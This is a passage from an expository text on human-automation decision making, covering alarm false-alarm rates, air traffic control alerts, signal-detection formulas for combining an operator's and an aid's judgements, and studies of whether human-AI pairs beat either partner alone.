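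An operator can doubt an alarm and still check it. The operator must check about 54 alarms for each real signal (5,090 ÷ 95). If each check takes a minute and always gives the right answer, finding a signal takes a little under an hour. A navy would spend that time to find a submarine, but a factory might not do so to find a scratched bottle. The sonar operators who left automatic detection off may have made a similar calculation.

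### What false alarms do to responses

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is responding when it sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well when it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe explain that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. The drop in compliance is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond slowly to alarms or ignore them because so many have been false.

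The distinction matters most when the operator has other work. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a moving cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while watching a small display of nearby aircraft. An alert was meant to warn them when another aircraft would pass within 3 miles. In the first experiment, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses among 80 aircraft. In the second, with a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

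With the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. Because the alert rarely missed a conflict, they presumably didn't need to check the traffic display while the alert was silent. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified in accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses.

This conclusion may not extend to rare events. More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course, so even with the lower threshold, 42 of 58 alarms (72%) were true. The experiments don't show how pilots would behave if only 2% of alarms were true. The two thresholds were also tested in separate experiments, which weakens the comparison between them.

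Air traffic control provides field data on alarms. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close together, and a minimum safe altitude warning means that an aircraft is too low. Managers at the US Federal Aviation Administration asked for a study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 22 facilities, using voice recordings to find out what the controllers did.

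| Controllers' responses | En route (between airports) | Terminal (near airports) |
|---|---|---|
| No response to a conflict alert | 62% | 44% |
| No response to an altitude warning | 91% | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, the agency's term for letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Controllers acted before the alert in 67% of the conflicts they responded to. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had gone away by itself.

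Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that they followed the system's rules correctly but gave the controller no useful information. The estimate seems to include both alerts that got no response and alerts that came after the controller had acted. En route, for example, these were 62% of alerts and two-thirds of the remaining 38%, which add up to about 87%. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored would therefore have been counted as a nuisance. The absence of errors suggests that this was uncommon, but even with no errors in at least 375 unanswered alerts, the true rate could be as high as about one in 125.

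In a second analysis, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked directly for the cry-wolf effect. They used radar tracks to classify 495 conflict alerts as true or false. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Here too, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

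Allendoerfer and colleagues advised the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alerting rules substantially. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), an account of nearly the same alerts, reports that the data covered only five facilities. Even at the best of these, more than a quarter of alerts were false, so the comparison can't show how controllers would respond to a system whose alerts were nearly always true.

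Controllers are also less dependent on alerts than many operators, because they watch the traffic continuously and usually know about a conflict before the alert. An operator who is busy elsewhere has only the alarm, and would lose much more by ignoring it. Some alerting systems are also far worse than the American ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system for West African upper airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts classified as false.

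### Ways of combining two judgements

An operator who examines the evidence on every case, with or without an alarm, can combine their own judgement with the detector's verdict. Suppose the operator has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and the automated detector, or aid, has a sensitivity of 2.0. These are d₁ and d₂ in the table. Half of the contacts are submarines, misses and false alarms are equally serious, and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's.

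| Strategy | What the operator does | Sensitivity of the pair | Result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the strength of both sets of evidence, weighting each by its d′ | √(d₁² + d₂²) | 2.50 | 89% |
| Equal weighting | Averages them with equal weights | (d₁ + d₂)/√2 | 2.47 | 89% |
| Contingent criterion | Hears only yes or no from the aid, and needs less evidence after a yes than after a no | About √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3d₁d₂) | 2.3 | 87% |
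| Best decides | Leaves every case to whichever of the two is better | The larger of d₁ and d₂ | 2.00 | 84% |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, sides with the aid as often as the aid is right overall | Calculated from the mixed hit and false-alarm rates | 1.91 | 83% |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | Calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates | 1.74 | 81% |

The formula for optimal weighting comes from adding signal and noise separately. The operator multiplies each observer's evidence by that observer's d′, here 1.5 and 2, and adds the results. A submarine raises this total by 1.5 × 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 6.25. Independent noise partly cancels, so the total's standard deviation is only √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. The combined d′ is therefore 6.25 / 2.5 = 2.5.

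Equal weighting is almost as good here because the two observers do not differ much in sensitivity. It becomes harmful when one is much less sensitive than the other. If the operator's d′ were 0.5, equal weighting would give a combined d′ of (0.5 + 2)/√2 = 1.77, which is lower than the aid's own d′ of 2.

Both kinds of averaging require the aid to report the strength of its evidence, but an ordinary alarm gives only a yes or no. The contingent-criterion strategy, which Robinson and Sorkin described in 1985, is the best response to a yes or no. In this example the aid has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, so its yes multiplies the odds of a submarine by 84 ÷ 16 = 5.3, and its no divides them by the same number. The best criterion for an operator working alone is 0.75. With the aid, the operator should lower it to −0.36 after a yes and raise it to 1.86 after a no.

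With those criteria, the operator confirms 97% of the submarines that the aid reported and 64% of its false alarms. When the aid reports no submarine, the operator still reports 36% of the submarines it missed and 3% of the harmless contacts. Together they achieve a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. An operator can therefore use a yes-or-no aid without always obeying it or ignoring it, by overruling it only when the evidence against it is strong.

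Settling disagreements by coin flip is worse than using the aid alone. When the operator and the aid agree, their shared answer stands. When they disagree, each answer is chosen half the time, so the pair's hit rate is the average of the operator's 77% and the aid's 84%, and its false-alarm rate is the average of 23% and 16%. Probability matching, which means following the aid 84% of the time because it is right 84% of the time, also lowers accuracy, but by less. An operator who picks the other 16% at random will mostly be overruling correct verdicts.

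A simpler rule is to report a submarine if either observer gives a positive response. This gives 96% hits with 35% false alarms, a d′ of about 2.2. It suits cases where misses are very serious, though the operator will have many more false reports to deal with.

Even a perfect user gains little from an aid that is much better or worse than they are. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible results for people who receive a yes or no. The approximate formula in the table is theirs, and it assumes that somebody has set the aid's threshold to suit the pair. For a person with a d′ of 1, they found:

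| Aid's d′ | Best possible d′ for the pair | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 2.06 | 0.06 |

The losses from misjudging an aid can be much larger than these gains. Trusting a poor aid too much can make the pair perform worse than the person alone, and trusting an excellent aid too little can make the pair perform worse than the aid alone. If the person and the aid are equally sensitive, misplaced trust mostly just forfeits the gains. Meyer and Kuchar advise designers to consider leaving the job to the better observer when the two differ greatly in sensitivity, unless the aid or the person brings some other benefit. An aid might, for example, reduce the operator's effort or help them keep track of the wider situation.

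A review of earlier experiments found that people gave accurate aids too little weight, yet kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. Accepting worthless warnings is a form of automation bias, but in these signal-detection tasks, people with a good aid more often relied on it too little than too much.

### Sorting blue dots from orange

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to these strategies. Volunteers in Australia, mostly in their late teens and twenties, saw squares filled with blue and orange dots and had to say which colour was dominant. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The volunteers pretended to be geologists sorting two strains of a mineral.

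On half the trials the volunteers had an aid, a simulated detector with a d′ of 3. Its verdict appeared for a second before the picture. The experimenters told them that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. Each person did 50 practice trials without the aid and 50 with it, then 100 of each kind, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 volunteers. In the first, the aid gave a colour and a number showing how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third was like the first, but volunteers gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for a mistake.

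| Experiment | Hits and false alarms without the aid | Hits and false alarms with the aid | Average gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and strength | 82%, 14% | 90%, 10% | 0.48 |
| Colour only | 83%, 13% | 89%, 8% | 0.55 |
| Colour, strength and points | 82%, 14% | 90%, 10% | 0.58 |

The aid raised the volunteers' accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but copying its verdict every time would have made them right 93% of the time. A person with a d′ of 2, roughly that of the unaided volunteers, could in principle have reached a d′ of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 by optimally weighting their own judgement and the aid's, and been right about 96% of the time.

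Bartlett and McCarley used each person's unaided performance to calculate how well that person would have done with each strategy. The next table combines the three experiments. A positive number means that people would have done better with the strategy than they did.

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus people's actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | +0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, with the best criteria | +0.69 |
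| Yes if either says yes | +0.46 |
| Best decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

People did better than the coin flip and about as well as probability matching. They probably weren't using probability matching, however, because it would have made them agree with the aid much more often. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people shifted their criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. An alternative account, in which each person defers to the aid at random at their own fixed rate, fitted the answers equally well. The researchers preferred the first account because the second required people to have no common tendency, with rates spread evenly from never to always.

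Whether people respond to the aid by shifting their criterion or by giving way at random could matter to a designer. People who shift their criterion overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, which is when overruling it is most likely to be right, whereas people who give way at random overrule it just as often when they are unsure. Varying how obvious the dominant colour is would help to tell the two accounts apart.

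The volunteers had little experience with the aid, nothing serious depended on their answers, and they were instructed to use their own best judgement, which may have encouraged them to disagree with the aid. Half the trials were "signals", so the experiments also didn't test how people use an aid when signals are rare. But the volunteers had been told how reliable the aid was and received feedback on every trial, which is more help than most operators get.

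The shortfall seems to grow as the aid becomes more valuable. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested 127 people, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. They compared the results with the best contingent criterion (calculated in a supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*). People fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when their own task was hardest, because they did not increase their dependence on the aid enough in either situation.

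More accurate aids can still be worth buying. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, while one that was right 60% of the time did not. The 60% aid had a d′ of only about 0.5, so even with optimal weighting it would raise a person's d′ only from 2.0 to 2.06.

People may be better at combining opinions with each other than with an automated aid. A conference abstract, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people. Changing how the aid presents its verdict has not yet solved this problem. In Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, the format made no difference to how much people depended on the aid.

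For now, a designer who knows how well the operator and the aid perform separately would be unwise to promise that together they will do as well as the optimal formula predicts. Bartlett and McCarley suggest using probability matching as a rough forecast of the pair's performance. With this forecast, the designer can see that the pair may do worse than a good aid alone, though the forecast needs testing on other tasks.

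### When both have the same information

All these formulas assume that the operator and the aid make independent errors. If a burst of noise fools both, their agreement is worth less than it appears. Let r be the correlation between the noise in the operator's evidence and the noise in the aid's, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Optimal weighting then gives:

d′ of the pair = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) ÷ (1 − r²)]

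For the operator with a d′ of 1.5 and the aid with a d′ of 2.0, the gain shrinks quickly:

| Correlation r | Best possible d′ for the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.75 the operator adds nothing to the aid. (Above that, the formula rises again, because an ideal user could subtract the operator's evidence to cancel some of the aid's noise, much as the ideal observer uses the neighbouring pixel in a CT scan. No operator is likely to do this in their head.)

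Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, gave a person and an alarm separate, partly overlapping or fully shared information about a system, while the person also did a tracking task. The more information the person and the alarm shared, the lower their combined sensitivity. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly when much of the information was shared, which Elvers and Elrif thought was the more realistic condition.

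An operator and a detector that use the same sensor will receive some of the same noise, but they won't necessarily make all the same mistakes. Sherwin's listeners, for example, ignored nearly all the bursts of noise that set off the electronic circuit. A designer should therefore run both on the same recordings and count how often both are wrong at once. If their mistakes usually coincide, giving the operator a separate source of information, such as the echo from an active sonar pulse, may help more than a slightly better detector.

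### Alarms that state their confidence

A yes-or-no alarm discards information because it sounds the same for a contact that barely crosses the threshold as for one far above it. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, keeps some of this information by using several levels, such as "possible" and "probable".

Graded alarms could be most useful when signals are rare. The detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate produced 5,090 alarms in 100,000 cases. A designer could add a stricter threshold, which only 0.1% of noise exceeds, and mark alarms above it as urgent.

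| Level | Alarms | True alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 158 | 58 | 37% |
| Ordinary | 4,932 | 37 | 0.8% |

The operator can check the urgent alarms immediately and the others when there is time. This way, the operator finds most of the signals in the first 158 checks, even though the detector is no more accurate than before.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while judging whether sets of four numbers came from a signal or from noise. A graded alarm showed how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the alarm improved judgements of the numbers when tracking was hard but did not affect tracking itself.

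Later results are less encouraging. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to the pilots' alert. Pilots responded faster with three levels when the tracking task was easy and more slowly when it was hard, so the extra level seemed to slow them when they most needed help. In the dot experiments, volunteers who saw the strength of the aid's evidence gained no more than those who saw only its colour.

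*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) tested whether the placement of the levels explains the conflict. Volunteers searched for a misshapen "cell" among less distorted ones, helped by a simulated aid whose sensitivity (d′) was always 2. The yes-or-no version always gave a verdict and was right 84% of the time. Three graded versions could also answer "uncertain", and the more often they did so, the more reliable their remaining verdicts were (90%, 94% and 96%). Every version helped people detect targets. The graded ones tended to help more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

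Swanson also reviews experiments in which graded alarms did help. Drivers in a simulator did better when the loudness of a skid or collision warning matched the urgency, partly because the all-or-nothing alarm startled them into reacting too abruptly. In another experiment, a graded alert improved decisions when the system was prone to false alarms but not when it was prone to misses. This would make sense if the levels mainly help people sort through alarms, since levels can't help with signals that never trigger an alarm.

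Some of the disagreement may arise because the effects are small. In the example with sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0, replacing the detector's yes or no with the full strength of its evidence can raise accuracy from 87% to at most 89%. An experiment with a few dozen people could easily miss a gain that size, and the gain would be smaller if people used the extra information poorly. The potential benefit is much larger when an operator has thousands of alarms and must decide which to check first, but most of these experiments used frequent signals and so did not test that situation.

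Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended graded alerts for air traffic controllers too, with alerts becoming more conspicuous as a situation becomes more urgent. But urgency and likelihood can differ. Two aircraft may be certain to come too close in three minutes, or have a small chance of doing so in twenty seconds. A single scale from mild to severe would not show the controller which of these applies, so designers should decide whether the levels represent urgency or likelihood and tell controllers which they chose.

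## When does the pair beat the better of the two?

The volunteers who sorted blue dots from orange did better with an aid than alone, but worse than the aid would have done by itself. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that person and machine together do better than either does alone.

Not every system needs complementarity. If the law requires a human decision, an aid is worth having if the person decides better with it than without it. But if the machine could do the job alone, adding a person is justified only if it improves the results or serves another purpose, such as having someone take responsibility.

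The standard is also crude, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. A person who is right 40% of the time and a machine that is right 45% of the time achieve complementarity if together they are right 46% of the time, which may still be too inaccurate to be useful. The definition ignores the size of the gain and the time and training it required, and an overall gain can hide a loss on one type of case. Researchers can also measure complementarity only once they know the right answers, so an operator can't use it to decide whether to believe the machine about a contact on the screen.

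### Errors mended and verdicts spoiled

Suppose that whenever the person and the machine agree, their shared answer stands. The pair's answer then differs from the machine's only when the person overrules it. Overruling a yes-or-no verdict either mends an error or spoils a correct verdict, so:

pair's accuracy − machine's accuracy = share of cases the person mends − share the person spoils

As in the broken-leg case, the pair beats the machine only if the person mends more than they spoil.

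A similar equation compares the pair with the unaided person. Their answers differ only when the person gives way to the machine, so:

pair's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases the machine mends − share the machine spoils

Campagner and colleagues prove that, if the pair keeps every answer on which the person and the machine agree, complementarity occurs if and only if both differences are positive. When the machine is better than the person, a designer only needs to compare the pair with the machine, because a pair that beats the machine also beats the person.

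People sometimes abandon an answer even when the machine agrees with it. To account for this, an analyst can add to both differences the number of cases where the person and the machine were both wrong but the final answer was right, minus the number where both were right but the final answer was wrong.

### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then gave a final answer. In the knee-scan study, the machine alone was right in 1,242 of 1,548 judgements and the doctors alone in 1,181. By keeping their own answers when the machine disagreed, the doctors corrected 202 of its errors but overrode 238 of its correct diagnoses, a net loss of 36 compared with the machine alone. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the machine had agreed. The pair was therefore right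 in 1,196 judgements, more than the doctors alone but fewer than the machine.

In the table, the last two columns cover cases where only one of the two was right at first.

| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Pair | Doctors kept their answer when only they were right | Doctors switched when only the machine was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
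| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

In the first four studies, the machine was better than the doctors, and the pair failed to beat the machine. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages the human corrections that the pair needs.

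The counts better fit a different explanation, that doctors switched to the machine's answer too seldom. In the four failures, they kept 85% to 91% of the answers that only they had right, so the machine had hardly discouraged them from correcting it. But they also kept most of their wrong answers. A stronger machine is more often right when the doctor is wrong, so a doctor who seldom switches misses more correct answers.

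Five of the seven machines were simulations. Doctors most readily followed the advice of the two real ones, for spinal X-rays and growths in the large bowel, but seven studies are too few to show whether that matters.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

If people are poor at deciding when to defer, a designer might prefer a fixed rule for combining the two answers. To write that rule, the designer needs to know whether the operator and the automated system make errors on the same cases, as well as how accurate each is overall. Two equally accurate observers may fail on different cases, but if they fail on the same ones, choosing between their answers gains nothing.

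A pair can do worse than either partner alone, even when both give calibrated probabilities for every case. Calibrated means that of the contacts a partner calls 90% likely to be submarines, nine in ten are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situation, do worse than the less accurate partner, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner.

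The following 225 contacts show how this can happen.

| Contacts | Person's estimate | Machine's estimate | Real submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 90% | 90% | 180 |
| 20 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 5 |

Both partners are calibrated. The person and the machine each give a 90% chance of a submarine for 200 contacts, of which 180 are submarines, and a 20% chance for 25 contacts, of which 5 are. Each makes 25 mistakes alone and is right 89% of the time. A rule that follows the more confident partner reports a submarine in all 40 disagreements and is wrong every time. It also misses the 5 submarines that both partners rate at 20%, so it makes 45 mistakes and is right only 80% of the time. Averaging the two estimates gives 55% in each disagreement and leads to the same 45 mistakes.

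Past records would solve the problem here by showing that no earlier disagreement involved a submarine. The pair could then report a contact only when both partners say yes, which would produce just 5 mistakes. According to Peng and colleagues, a gain is possible if the partners' errors are independent or if there are data on how their answers are related. The formulas for combining d′ in the previous section assumed independent errors.

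The theorem allows one exception, in which one partner makes the decisions and the other overrules only when completely certain. This is safe because a calibrated partner who is completely certain is always right. Real operators, however, are sometimes wrong when they claim to be certain.

### Evidence that both already have

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harm shared evidence does when a person combines their own opinion with a machine's. In their model, the person and the machine each average a set of clues. Overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

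Two opinions can provide stronger evidence together than either could alone if their errors are independent. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. A positive verdict from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, positive verdicts from both mean an 83.1% chance, which may be enough to justify treatment.

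With overlap, a person who treats the machine's opinion as independent counts the shared clues twice. Let p be the evidence available to everyone beforehand, h the person's evidence, m the machine's evidence and λ the overlap. The model measures evidence as one divided by the variance of the error, and T is p + h + m. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 ÷ (p + h)
- machine alone: 1 ÷ (p + m)
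- person with the machine's advice: 1 ÷ T + 2λm ÷ T²

If p, h and m are all 1, each partner alone has an error of 0.5. If the partners share half of their clues, the person using the machine's advice has an error of 1/3 + 1/9 = 0.44, so the advice helps. If they share 90%, the error is 1/3 + 1.8/9 = 0.53, and the person would do better without the advice.

The next table shows how strong the machine has to be for the pair to beat both partners, with p and h fixed at 1.

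| Overlap | Machine's evidence at which the pair is best |
|---|---|
| 25% | Up to 2.6 |
| 50% | Up to 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| 75% or more | Never |

A machine below the range makes the person's judgement worse, and a machine above it does better alone than with the person. If machines keep improving and people don't change how they use them, every pair in this model will eventually do worse than its machine alone. The advice would never worsen the judgement of someone who allowed correctly for the overlap.

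Amin and colleagues did not test the model on people. They assumed that people ignore overlap completely but otherwise weigh the advice correctly, whereas the dot-sorting volunteers gave a good aid too little weight. The exact limits are therefore less useful than the model's general implication that designers should build machines that supply what the person is missing.

### A hundred experiments

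*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. It reports effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
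| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better partner, where people were better | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better partner, where the machine was better | −0.54 |

People usually performed better with a machine than alone, but the pair usually performed worse than the better partner alone. The estimated difference between the pair and the better partner was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Bias towards publishing successes is unlikely to explain this result, since it would presumably have made pairs look better than they are.

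The effect of pairing people with a machine depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, the machine was right 73% of the time. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

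Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. But people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and stubbornness could produce much the same pattern. Someone who usually sticks to their own answer loses little by it when they are better than the machine, but a lot when they are worse. Counts like those from the medical studies can distinguish these explanations, but average scores can't.

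Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that required a choice between fixed options (−0.27). Classifying contacts is a task of this kind. Pairs seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though that gain was not statistically significant. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

The experiments end in mid-2023, so the averages are weak evidence of how people work with today's models. The difference between +0.46 and −0.54 may hold up better. If it does, better machines will make complementarity rarer, because people will be the better partner at fewer tasks.

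### Routing by confidence

Routing means sending each case to the person or to the machine by a rule fixed in advance. The usual rule is to use the machine's answer when its confidence is high and the person's answer otherwise.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 members of the public. Their 1,886 questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long documents and the detection of deception. The model answered each question 20 times and gave a confidence score each time. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and tested the rules on the rest. They left out one set of questions on which the model was almost perfect.

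On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

There was little to gain from handing questions to people, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of them. The model's confidence also failed to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The questions the model was unsure about were often hard for people too. On a test sample of its least confident answers, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%, so handing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

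Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test in which the pair had a better chance of beating the better of the two. They collected 3,957 questions that involved checking facts, reasoning, or judging the behaviour of AI systems. There were 416 participants, and the most common answer among three people counted as the human answer. The table compares the human answers with those of Sonnet, a model from Anthropic.

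| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, would fail only on the 22.0% of cases where both were wrong, so it would score 78.0%, or 12.7 percentage points more than the model alone. In general, perfect routing improves on the better partner by the share of cases that only the weaker partner gets right.

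People also made better partners for a model than another model did. On questions held back for testing, perfect routing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would score 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with people. Human and machine errors still overlapped considerably. Both were wrong on 22% of questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent.

Real routing rules achieved almost none of this potential. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, model, type of human help and measure of confidence. For each, they reported the routing rule that scored best on the test questions, which overstates how well the rules work. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone.

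One reason is that the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. Calibration does not necessarily improve this separation. If only 80% of the answers labelled 95% confident are right, a designer can change the label to 80%, but that does not show which of those answers are wrong.

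The researchers chose question sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the potential on ordinary work is probably lower than 12.7%. The participants were not specialists, though, and a trained operator might correct more of a machine's errors in their own field.

### Advice that removes the corrections

Both groups of researchers also tested whether a model's advice could improve people's answers. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

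Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. One showed several possible answers in random order, and the other divided the question into parts, many of which the model had already filled in.

| | Several answers (Sonnet) | Divided question (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People's accuracy when the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
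| Change in people's accuracy when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with several answers and to 64.5% with divided questions. But a pair can beat the model only through cases where the person is right and the model is wrong. When several answers were shown, those cases fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%, and the score that perfect routing could reach fell from 78.0% to about 72%. Advice can therefore slightly raise people's accuracy while making them much less useful as a check on the model.

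Shi and colleagues recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so differences between the participants may account for some of the drop. The researchers suggest asking people for a judgement before showing them any advice. The doctors in the seven medical studies worked this way, and they kept most of their correct answers when the machine was wrong. In five of the studies, though, they also ignored most of the machine's good advice, so asking first may preserve people's mistakes as well as their corrections.

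### Where pairs have gained

Some pairs have done better than either partner alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much raised storage costs. A standard formula calculated a recommended order each period, and in some versions a language model reviewed that recommendation and made its own.

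| Who decided | Profit score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People advised by the language model scored about 10% more than the better of the model alone and people advised only by the formula. Every player had some advice, so the experiment did not test unaided people. There was no such gain when people instead gave the model occasional guidance.

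The average could beat both baselines even if no player did better than they could have done alone or by copying the machine, because weak players might copy it while strong players ignore it. No participant played the same product both with and without the language model, so Baek and colleagues could not measure each player's gain directly and instead compared the distributions of scores. For example, if 70% of players would score below 0.5 by taking the better of their own result and the machine's, but only 30% of players using the machine's advice score below 0.5, then at least 40% of players must have gained, however the two groups match up. They estimated that the minimum share of players who gained was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product.

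The players helped partly by noticing things that the language model missed. Some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock in transit. The model did not always detect this, and players corrected for it by ordering more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and to the seasons. The model could do all of this too, but it and the players did not always make mistakes at the same time.

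The game also gave players a chance to learn, since they saw the demand after every order and could read the language model's reasoning. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments lack such opportunities. They re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that a typical study had a single session with 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case.

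| Pair against the better partner | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the machine explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. Explanations without feedback may persuade people to accept wrong answers, while feedback lets them learn which explanations to trust. Feedback made no clear difference when the machine gave no explanation. The dot-sorting experiments fit this, because the volunteers received feedback on every trial but no explanations, and still did worse than the aid alone.

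None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so Berger and colleagues are comparing studies that also differ in their tasks, machines and participants. An experiment that assigned feedback at random would be a much better test of its effect. Sonar operators could get feedback by practising on recordings with known answers.

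## Who should look first, and who should decide?

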